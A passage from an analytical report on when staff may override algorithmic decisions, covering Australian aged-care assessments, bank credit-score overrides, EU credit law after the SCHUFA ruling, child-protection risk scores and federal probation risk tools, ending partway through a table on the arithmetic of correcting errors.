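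None of these percentages measures how often the algorithm is clinically wrong. People who ask for a review are not typical, and they are few compared with the 200,000 or more assessments completed in a year. Reviewers presumably also have to follow section 81-10. If so, they can raise Mrs Novak's level when an answer was wrong, but must affirm it when the answers were right, even if they think the level is unsuitable. The high rate of change would then suggest that wrong answers are common among people who ask for a review, and the 92 affirmed decisions would not show that a clinician agreed with the result.

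### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government

Anderson published the findings of his investigation on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

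EconoTimes and SocialMag report that Anderson's investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, and EconoTimes adds that it did not establish how often people got a wrong result. Anderson wanted an independent clinical evaluation to do that. Some coverage could leave readers thinking that Anderson had tested the algorithm and found it inaccurate. For example, Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* says that many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate.

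He did examine the department's administration, and harshly criticized it, saying the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" that it had created. The trials and consultations it cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had also failed to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That failure is also a problem for supporters of overrides, because an unqualified assessor's clinical judgment may be no better than the algorithm's result. The department would need to check qualifications before letting assessors replace results.

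The bill to restore overrides came from Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care. It would let assessors change a result when, in their clinical judgment, it was inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment. The Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, according to a petition addressed to Rae, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

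The government prefers to send difficult cases to the department. In July 2026 it announced a procedure for assessors to refer results they thought were wrong, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. In October it announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Reviewers will be able to make the exceptions that assessors cannot only if they can set a funding level other than the one the answers produce, because rechecking the answers would just repeat what existing reviews do. The government has also promised an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, to be published in the first half of 2027.

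A Senate committee's interim report of late November 2026 made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reports the recommendation on overrides, and HeadTopics adds that the committee wanted clinicians to have this power at the point of assessment. Someone whose health is failing may not have the months or the energy to pursue a review. An assessor who could act at once would also still remember details such as the stairs.

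Australia may soon face the same problem in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people fear "robo-planning". A planner who could correct the assessment but not the budget would have the same temptation as Mrs Novak's assessor to adjust the answers. The scheme could avoid one of the home care programme's mistakes by first running the tools alongside human decisions, as Taylor Fry advised for home care, and comparing the budgets before making the computer's binding.

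## Overriding credit scores

Banks have long let staff replace the computer's result with their own, which Australia's home care assessors may not do. American bank regulators accept the practice but expect a bank to count its overrides, record the reason for each and check how the loans turn out. Their guidance, from 1997 and 2007, is still useful because it sorts overrides by reason.

### From a scorecard to a decision

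A scorecard rates applicants by adding up points for facts that predicted repayment in the past. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 2007 manual for its examiners of credit card lenders, describes a typical sample for building a scorecard as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the analyst has to guess from the good and bad accounts.

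Suppose a simple scorecard gives points for four things. Mr Reyes gets 80 for paying every bill on time over the past two years, 35 for three years with the same employer, 35 because his oldest account is six years old, and only 15 for his use of credit, because he seems to be using 80 per cent of his available credit. His total of 165 is below the bank's cut-off of 210, so the bank turns him down.

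The cut-off is a business decision. If the bank earns $100 on each borrower who repays and loses $900 on each who defaults, it breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults. It would therefore set the cut-off at the score where about 10 per cent of past borrowers defaulted.

A cut-off can also go out of date. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gives an example. At first, 60 borrowers with a score of 200 repay for each one who does not. Later, only 30 do. The scorecard still ranks people in the right order, but the risk at that score has nearly doubled, and the bank may need to raise its cut-off.

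### Why staff override a score

A bank makes a low-side override when it approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override when it refuses one who scores above it. High-side overrides generally happen because staff learn something bad about the applicant, according to the FDIC manual chapter *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007).

Both regulators recognise three kinds of override. An informational override rests on something the scorecard did not take into account, such as large savings at the bank. A policy override follows managers' special rule for certain applications. An intuitive override rests on what the OCC calls "gut feeling". These categories describe the source of the reason, but not whether the employee was correcting an error or exercising discretion.

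Suppose first that Mr Reyes's credit report is misleading. He owes $2,400 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so he is using 24 per cent of his credit. But his card company does not report limits, and the FDIC explains that a scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance instead. His was $3,000, which makes his use look like 80 per cent. The true figure would give him 70 points instead of 15 and bring his score to 220. An employee who sees his card statement and approves him might record the approval as an informational override, but it is a correction. Entering the right limit and running the scorecard again would be better, because Mr Reyes would then pass without an override.

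Suppose the applicant really is using 80 per cent of his credit, but has $40,000 in savings at the bank. There is no error to correct. If the bank tells staff to approve people with "adequate" savings, deciding whether $40,000 is adequate is judgment under an open term. If the bank leaves the decision to staff, the employee has discretion.

Suppose instead that the bank accepts its own mortgage customers at scores of 160 or more, and Mr Reyes is one of them. The managers wrote this exception to the cut-off into the policy, so the employee has nothing left to decide. A public agency that bound itself like this might be fettering its discretion, but a private bank is generally free to do so.

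Finally, an employee may approve Mr Reyes because he sounded honest on the phone, which is discretion if the bank allows it. The regulators' categories don't obviously cover an employee who expects him to default but approves him anyway because he needs a car to get to work. Hardship is a common reason for exceptions in benefits law, but bank regulators assume that overrides are meant to produce better loans.

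### Two hundred approvals below the cut-off

Suppose 4,000 applicants score below the cut-off in a year and the bank approves 200 of them. Under the OCC's formula, the low-side override rate is 200 divided by 4,000, or 5 per cent. The high-side rate is the number of applicants the bank refuses despite scores above the cut-off, divided by the total number who scored above it.

Some banks send applicants who score within a band, say from 190 to 210, to an employee for a decision, and then leave the whole band out of their override figures. This can make their override rate look lower. If 3,000 applicants scored below 190 and 30 of them got loans, such a bank would report an override rate of 1 per cent and leave out the 170 approvals within the band. The OCC considers this inappropriate and recommends measuring overrides from the top of the band.

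The OCC sets no general limit on override rates, because a reasonable rate depends on the product and on how the bank uses the scorecard. How a manager should respond to a rate of 5 per cent depends on the reasons for the overrides. In the invented figures below, half of the 4,000 applicants were men, and the scorecard predicted that 12 per cent of people with these scores would default.

| Reason for approval | Approved | Men | Women | Later defaulted | Default rate |
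|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data in the credit report | 30 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 3% |
| Other information | 50 | 25 | 25 | 4 | 8% |
| Bank policy | 70 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 11% |
| Employee's intuition | 50 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 24% |
| All | 200 | 130 | 70 | 25 | 12.5% |

Overrides of correct scores were riskier than the overall default rate suggests. That rate was about what the scorecard predicted, but it includes 30 people who fell below the cut-off only because their data were wrong. Of the other 170 borrowers, 24 defaulted (14 per cent), and half of those defaults came from the 50 approvals based on intuition.

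For the 30 corrections, the manager should find out which card companies fail to report limits and check whether the same fault affected any of the 3,800 people the bank refused. The borrowers staff approved on other information did better than predicted, so the bank might start asking every applicant about savings and add the answer to the scorecard. The mortgage customers defaulted slightly more often than the break-even rate of 10 per cent, so the bank has to decide whether keeping their business is worth the loss.

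Of the 50 intuitive approvals, 12 defaulted, twice as many as the scorecard predicted. With so few loans this could be bad luck, but if the prediction was right, chance would produce 12 or more defaults only about once in 70 tries. The OCC wants banks to phase out overrides that they cannot show to be effective, but it can take 18 to 24 months to see whether a borrower was a good risk. High-side overrides, in which the bank refuses someone whose score was good enough, are even harder to check because the bank cannot see whether that person would have repaid.

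Regulators care about default rates because a bank uses the scorecard's predictions to plan for losses, and those predictions become unreliable if it approves many people below the cut-off. The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off at all. It also warns examiners about banks that report no exceptions to their lending policies, because a policy may be so general that nothing counts as an exception.

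Overrides also raise a concern about discrimination. The OCC reasons that if a bank decides by score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different results is not unequal treatment. The scorecard may still disadvantage a group. But when staff can override it, they may phone one applicant to ask about a missed payment and refuse another without asking.

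In the example, the bank approved 6.5 per cent of the men below the cut-off and 3.5 per cent of the women. Half of that gap comes from the policy on mortgage customers, perhaps only because more of the men had mortgages there. The manager can check by looking for women who qualified under the policy but did not benefit. The other half comes from intuition, which helped 40 men and 10 women, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. OCC examiners may compare the people who benefited from overrides with refused applicants from a protected group who scored about as well. If the bank had not recorded its reasons, neither the manager nor the examiners could tell how much of the gap came from the policy and how much from intuition.

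### What loan officers add

People do not seem to be better than algorithms at predicting who will repay. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. Humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This is discouraging for low-side overrides, which involve applicants who look risky. However, the experiment compared human underwriters against an algorithm, whereas someone who overrides a score can also use the score.

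*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment that combined machine credit scores with lenders' discretion. The 428 lenders were trade creditors, companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scored customers from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit for each. The experiment covered nearly 500,000 customers. On 30 November 2018 the platform gave a random half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to incorporate their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment.

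Lenders could already depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Those with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 per cent more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' defaults (defined here as bills past their due date) fell by 13 per cent more than in the control group. These customers' debts also became less likely to end up with a collection agency.

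The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no measurable difference to payment by listed companies or by private companies that used social media. This suggests that overrides helped because a supplier may have information about a small, obscure customer that is unavailable to any model. One supplier, for example, had noted that a customer promised to pay eventually because it was grateful for 45 days' credit.

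Extra discretion made payment worse among customers whom many lenders were competing for. But orders also grew 68 per cent more for the lenders with the slider than for the others, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders may have accepted more risk to win sales. If so, a higher default rate among those customers would not show that the overrides were mistakes. The order data covered each lender as a whole, however, so nobody could check whether the riskier customers had placed the extra orders.

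Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board. *Machine plus man*, the version published in 2020, reports the same overall improvement in credit risk and orders. Even if the result is right, it may not apply to consumer lending, because a supplier deals with the same customer month after month, while a loan officer may speak to an applicant only once.

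*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender where that conversation lasted about half an hour. The company had left all its decisions to AI from 2021 until mid-2023. A legal cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover the losses, and the AI was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024, so the officers were clearly not treating its recommendation as a cut-off. A low-side override rate would instead measure the share of the AI's recommended refusals that the officers approved.

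Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The AI proposed an amount and an interest rate even when it recommended refusal. The officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5 per cent of the money lent, although they increased it in 52 per cent of cases. Officers did better when their notes contained information such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might still have a weekly target to meet. They also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner.

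In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers explicitly on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. After that, information of this kind helped more and personal connections did less harm, but fatigue and complicated applications did more harm. These findings are correlations, and the sample contains only loans that the officers approved, so it cannot show how often they were right to refuse someone. Still, with an average loss of 0.5 per cent, hiring people to improve the AI's terms was not worthwhile unless the company gained enough from lending to customers whom the AI would have turned away.

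A lender's instructions to its officers may matter as much as their power to override. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Together with the Chinese results, this is a reason to require officers to write down what they know that the score leaves out, since an officer with nothing to write is probably relying on intuition.

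### When the score is the decision

American regulators mostly look at overrides from the bank's side. A German woman raised a different problem after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had used information from SCHUFA, a company that scores consumers for its business customers. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

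In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. When a score counts as a decision, SCHUFA may produce it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, with safeguards that include a right to human intervention.

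How often a bank overrides a score therefore helps determine whether the score legally counts as the decision. The bank in the earlier example refused 95 per cent of the people below its cut-off. If it had bought its scores from an agency, that would closely resemble refusing "in almost all cases", although the court gave no percentage. American regulators want a bank with a reliable scorecard to override it sparingly. A European bank that followed their advice would make the agency's score more likely to count as the decision.

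The ruling also leaves applicants with the practical difficulty of finding the right person to review their case. Someone at SCHUFA can remove another person's unpaid debt from a file and recalculate the score, but cannot grant a loan. A loan officer can grant the loan but may not know why the score is low. An applicant who thinks her data is wrong therefore needs someone at SCHUFA, while one who wants the lender to consider her savings needs the loan officer.

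### The right to human intervention in consumer credit

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, gives applicants a right against the lender itself whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on such processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an officer make a real decision with the score's help, but the directive would still apply.

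The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It works through national legislation, so an applicant relies on the law of her own country. Countries generally may not depart from the directive's provisions, but their legislatures and courts may still have to decide what its less precise words mean.

An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing, a chance to express her own point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. A lender that buys its scores will have difficulty explaining them because, as the SCHUFA case showed, it may know little about how they are calculated. It will probably have to demand more information from the agencies.

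The directive's wording suggests that a "review" means making a new judgment rather than rechecking the first assessment, though the directive does not specify which. A chance to express a point of view would be almost useless if the reviewer could only check the data and the arithmetic, and the directive elsewhere calls this a right to "human assessment". But the article on creditworthiness does not guarantee a different result or require a reviewer who had no part in the first decision.

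If Mr Reyes applied to a European lender that had his credit limit wrong, rechecking the data would be enough. The directive requires accurate information, so the lender would have to correct the figure and assess him again. If the data was right and he pointed to his savings, rechecking it would not help him. The lender may grant credit only if the borrower is "likely" to repay, so the reviewer would have to judge whether his savings made repayment likely. Ignoring the savings because the scorecard doesn't count them would hardly be a review of the assessment.

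The same condition prevents a reviewer from making an exception out of sympathy. If Mr Reyes will probably default, the lender must not give him the loan, however badly he needs the car. Even if the reviewer decides that he will probably repay, the lender can still refuse, because the article does not oblige it to lend to everyone who passes the test.

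## Overriding risk scores in child protection and probation

A worker's decision to depart from a risk score is harder to judge in child protection than in lending. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an agency that leaves a family alone may never learn whether a child there needed help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave researchers a rare opportunity to study such decisions. The county's computer showed workers some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare the workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

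### How the Allegheny score enters a decision

A call screener handles each report about a child and recommends whether to send an investigator. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the statute defines it. Screeners have discretion over the other reports, most of which allege neglect. Until August 2016, they relied on professional judgment, using what the caller told them and the county's records on the family. The records covered earlier child protection cases, courts, jails and other services, and the county gave little guidance on how to weigh them.

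The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns records into a score from 1 to 20. The version introduced in 2016 estimated each child's chance of being reported again and of being removed from home. It displayed on screen the highest score for any child in the report.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how screeners use a county's risk-scoring tool. Screeners read the allegations and the records before running the tool. If the score is 18 or more and a child is 16 or younger, the county's default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve a decision not to. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends no investigation, but a screener can choose to have the family investigated without a supervisor's special approval. Between these extremes there is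 no default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The county originally called the top category a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could waive it and often did. No law requires a visit to a family with a score of 19, so a screener who departs from a correct score is using discretion that the county deliberately left in place. A wrong score is different because it can lead the county to apply its default to the wrong family.

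### Decisions made with miscalculated scores

The fault made some database searches return zero when they should have found records. Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old often arrives at school hungry, and the county has investigated the family three times before. If the search misses those investigations, the screen might show a risk score of 12 instead of 19, and a worker could close the report without asking a supervisor.

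*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw for calls from August 2016 to December 2017 with scores recalculated later from the county's records. The recalculated scores were imperfect because records change. For example, an investigator might since have identified a different adult as the perpetrator. But the researchers thought such changes mattered less than the false zeros. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

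Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, the agency accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 per cent of the second. When a family should have had the high-risk flag, workers investigated about as often whether or not the flag appeared.

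Workers did less well at overriding mistaken flags. They investigated 57 per cent of the families flagged by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged families.

The same researchers qualified these results two years later in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They had only 41 wrongly flagged calls to analyse, so a rate of 57 per cent could easily be 15 points too high or too low, and the difference from 66 per cent might be chance. The reanalysis also found hints of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Wrongly flagged families seemed more likely to be investigated and less likely to need services afterwards, but there were too few of them to be sure.

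Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict from the other data which scores would be wrong, so the errors were not random. A false zero changes a score only when a family has something on record, so families with understated scores may have been unusually troubled. Workers could have worried about them for reasons unrelated to the fault.

This makes it hard to say how much correcting went on. One screener might find the three earlier investigations in the database and realise that 12 is too low for the hungry child's family. Another might ignore the score and send an investigator because the teacher says nobody is home at night. Both restore the result the county's policy called for, but only the first has noticed an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the figures behind each score, which suggests that they generally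 missed it. Showing the figures could also have backfired, if workers had trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

The study is still good evidence that people can limit the damage from a wrong score when they have other information. Allegheny's screeners had the call itself and direct access to the records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. That experience may become less common. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had worked without the tool.

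Even an alert screener could not fully make up for a missing flag. If she wrongly decided against an investigation, the software would not require a supervisor to approve her decision, and only repairing the software could restore that safeguard.

### Departing from a correct score

Most of Allegheny's scores were calculated properly, and workers departed from many of those too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores. The county then supplied better data because the original files had sometimes confused one child with another. The figures below for this study come from the rerun, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The reanalysis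 of the software fault, also in the table, counted calls instead of children and compared Black children with all others.

| Share investigated | Before the tool | Workers using the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues: Black children | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| White children | 42.7% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Gap | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues: calls involving Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
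| Other calls | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |

In both studies, workers using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the score would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. The first study's comparison also exaggerates the difference, because following the scores would have meant investigating 58 per cent of all the children, more than workers investigated in either group. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same, and the score alone still produced a larger racial gap than the workers did, though the difference was smaller.

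A smaller gap does not show that the workers were correcting errors. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a co-author's account of the study, describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. To this worker, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The prison record was accurate, and such records may help the model predict removal. The worker used discretion in deciding that the record should not count.

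Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers at the agency. Workers knew things about a family's situation that were not available to the model, and they knew that it was designed for a different goal from theirs. The score is a prediction covering up to two years, while a screener is often asking whether the child is safe now. A screener can therefore accept that a score of 17 is a fair prediction and still see no reason to send anyone this week. Workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, so agreeing with a score did not always mean they believed it.

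Decisions to override a score also involve value judgments. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that child welfare workers have traditionally considered what protects a family as well as what puts it at risk. A model trained to predict removals may give little weight to a grandmother who lives next door. Saxena and colleagues, who developed their framework during eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, argued that algorithms there should take more account of families' strengths and should support, not replace, workers' discretion. This is a view about what the agency should value, so recalculating a score could not prove it right or wrong.

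Comparisons of accuracy also don't settle whether workers or the score make better decisions. In the original data, the score alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers were right for 46.5 per cent. In the better data, workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also objected to judging workers by how well their decisions predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, since the workers were trying to do something else.

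### When a default replaces some discretion

In the newest study of Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues examined almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the racial gap changed once workers had the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, and by 6.0 points, or about 65 per cent, for families in the highest-risk group.

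The county's default limits workers' judgment most for the riskiest families. Workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been, but they also became less unequal when the county introduced this limit. Both can be true if the workers and the model have different biases. The earlier studies found little or no change in the gap, perhaps because they covered a shorter period.

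A narrower racial gap would be harmful if it came from missing more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted cases in which the agency did not investigate a report and the child was removed within six months. The rate of such cases fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Unnecessary investigations also fell. However, these are before-and-after comparisons, and two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool. The overall racial gap also partly returned in later years, while the improvement in the highest-risk group lasted. I put more weight on the result for that group than on the overall figure.

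### A trial of a score that workers could ignore

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county (*Better Together?*, 2025, revised February 2026). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For some of the 4,681 cases, selected at random, they could look up a score that predicted the chance of the child's removal within two years. They didn't have to look at the score, and they could investigate any case they chose.

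Teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they had it. Children in those cases had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. Yet the teams investigated no more families overall and, surprisingly, no more children with high scores. Instead they directed investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, especially in complicated cases.

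One explanation, based on the teams' notes, is that workers who had a score to sum up the family's history spent more of the discussion on what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They may also have considered whether a visit would help. A family can be at high risk even when another investigation would add nothing, and a model that predicts removal does not take this into account.

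This trial is the strongest evidence in child protection that people with a score and the freedom to ignore it can make good decisions, but it did not test overrides directly. Every team kept its discretion, because it was legally and practically impossible to include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a system would have performed and concluded that the teams probably did better. The trial also cannot separate corrections from other departures from the scores, because nobody introduced errors into the scores and checked whether workers found them. Only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so the trial's findings on race are less secure than those from Allegheny.

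### Policy and discretionary overrides

Some agencies list in advance the cases in which they expect a score to be overridden. In Structured Decision Making, a set of assessment forms that many American child protection agencies use, a worker's answers produce a risk level for the family. A policy override raises the risk to the highest level if the case meets a listed condition, such as a severe non-accidental injury. A discretionary override lets the worker change the level, usually by one step, for a reason not on the list. The worker must explain the reason and get a supervisor's approval.

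The US federal probation service makes the same distinction. Its officers supervise convicted people, many of them just out of prison. They use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person at one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. People at higher levels see their officer more often.

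The listed grounds for a policy override are a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal history. An override for any other reason is discretionary, and the officer must write a full justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds of override.

A policy override can still involve discretion. Officers have to judge whether someone is "persistently violent", a term open to interpretation, and the federal policy allowed them to raise a person's risk level on these grounds but did not make it automatic. Neither kind of override is meant for correcting errors. An officer can fix a wrong entry and score the person again, as with Mr Reyes's credit limit, so the override figures don't include these changes.

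### What overrides did to predictions of rearrest

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) analysed 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For people whose level an officer changed, the table shows the accuracy of the tool's original level, then that of the officer's.

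| Kind of override | Share of everyone assessed | Share raised to a higher level | Accuracy of the tool's level | Accuracy of the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 4.8% | Almost all | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other grounds | 0.7% | Almost all | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 98% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 10.6% | 99% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Overrides made the predictions worse, and overrides for sex offences worsened them the most. Officers moved 93 per cent of sex offenders to the highest risk level, which removed a useful distinction the tool had made between them. Within two years, police rearrested 6.5 per cent of those the tool had rated low and 25 per cent of those it had rated moderate.

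An earlier study, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), found that officers overrode 9.4 per cent of 58,524 assessments and lowered the risk level in only 2 per cent of those overrides. They moved 1,272 people from low risk to high. Police arrested 4.2 per cent of these people within a year, compared with 4.0 per cent of low-risk people whose level officers left unchanged and 32 per cent of people the tool rated high risk.

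One possible explanation is that the officers were right and close supervision kept these people out of trouble. Low-risk people whom officers moved to the top level had about three contacts a month with their officer or others involved in the case, compared with one for those left at the low level. The 2020 study dismisses this explanation because the total arrest rate was 15 per cent under either set of levels. But the rate had to be the same, since relabelling people cannot change how many of them the police arrested.

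The figures from 2016 are a better reason for doubt. People raised from low/moderate to high had an arrest rate of 10.8 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for those left at low/moderate. Among people who started at moderate, the rate was 21.0 per cent whether or not they were raised. If the people who were raised really were riskier, extra supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at all three levels. It is more likely that they were never much riskier than the tool said.

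Studies of other tools mostly agree. Cohen and colleagues review several from Canada and one from Ohio, in which overrides usually raised people's risk levels and reduced accuracy, although the fall in Ohio was too small to rule out chance. In Guay and Parent's 2018 study of 3,646 people in Canada, officers more often lowered risk levels (144 people) than raised them (93), and the predictions still got worse. Excessive caution therefore cannot fully explain why overrides reduce accuracy.

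Still, the test is somewhat unfair to the sex offence policy. It counts arrests for any offence, while an officer may be worried about one rare and terrible crime. The policy also recommended the top level as an initial precaution, which the officer could lower after looking into the person's background. The probation service has since told officers to complete that investigation before they assign a level, which seems a better way to address the same worry.

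### The reasons officers gave

In the 2016 study, the written justifications showed that 45 per cent of the overrides officers had filed as discretionary rested on one of the listed policy grounds. Cohen and colleagues moved these to the policy category before counting, so their figures differ from the service's own. An agency that relied on its officers' labels would have greatly overestimated how often they went beyond the list.

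More than half of the reasons for overrides in the 2020 study concerned factors the tool already measured, such as drug problems and criminal history. An officer who raises someone's risk level because of a long record is counting that record twice. The fall in accuracy suggests that officers weighted these factors worse than the tool did, though an officer may reasonably suspect that the tool gives a long record too little weight.

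Other reasons had little to do with risk. In about 9 per cent of discretionary overrides, the officer mentioned that a court had ordered electronic monitoring of the person's location, which takes a lot of staff time. The officer may have agreed with the tool about the risk and raised the level because the case needed more hours. If so, rearrest figures cannot show whether the decision was good, and the record describes the person as more dangerous than the officer believed.

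Cohen and colleagues want officers to use overrides sparingly but do not recommend a ban. Officers who could not override might change their answers to get the risk level they wanted, as home care assessors in Australia could. Developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10 per cent of assessments, or even 2 to 3 per cent, but nobody has worked out the best rate. A limit would also treat overrides made to get more hours for a case the same as those based on a hunch about someone's character. The probation service could remove some overrides without restricting anyone's judgment by letting officers request more time on a case while keeping the risk level the same.

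## Measuring whether overrides make decisions better

An agency that lets staff override its software's decisions needs to know whether fewer decisions are wrong afterwards. Counting overrides would not have shown that federal probation officers' overrides mostly made predictions worse. When overrides correct misapplied rules, the agency can check whether they reduce errors, because each case has a right result.

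### The arithmetic of correction

Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose staff at a benefits agency review 1,000 decisions, of which 5 per cent are wrong. They fix 60 per cent of the 50 errors, or 30. They also wrongly change 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or 38. After the review, 58 decisions are wrong, up from 50. Staff missed 20 of these errors and created the other 38. An agency that measured only the share of errors fixed would wrongly conclude that the review was working.

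| Software's error rate (e) | Errors detected (d) | Correct decisions wrongly changed (f) | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
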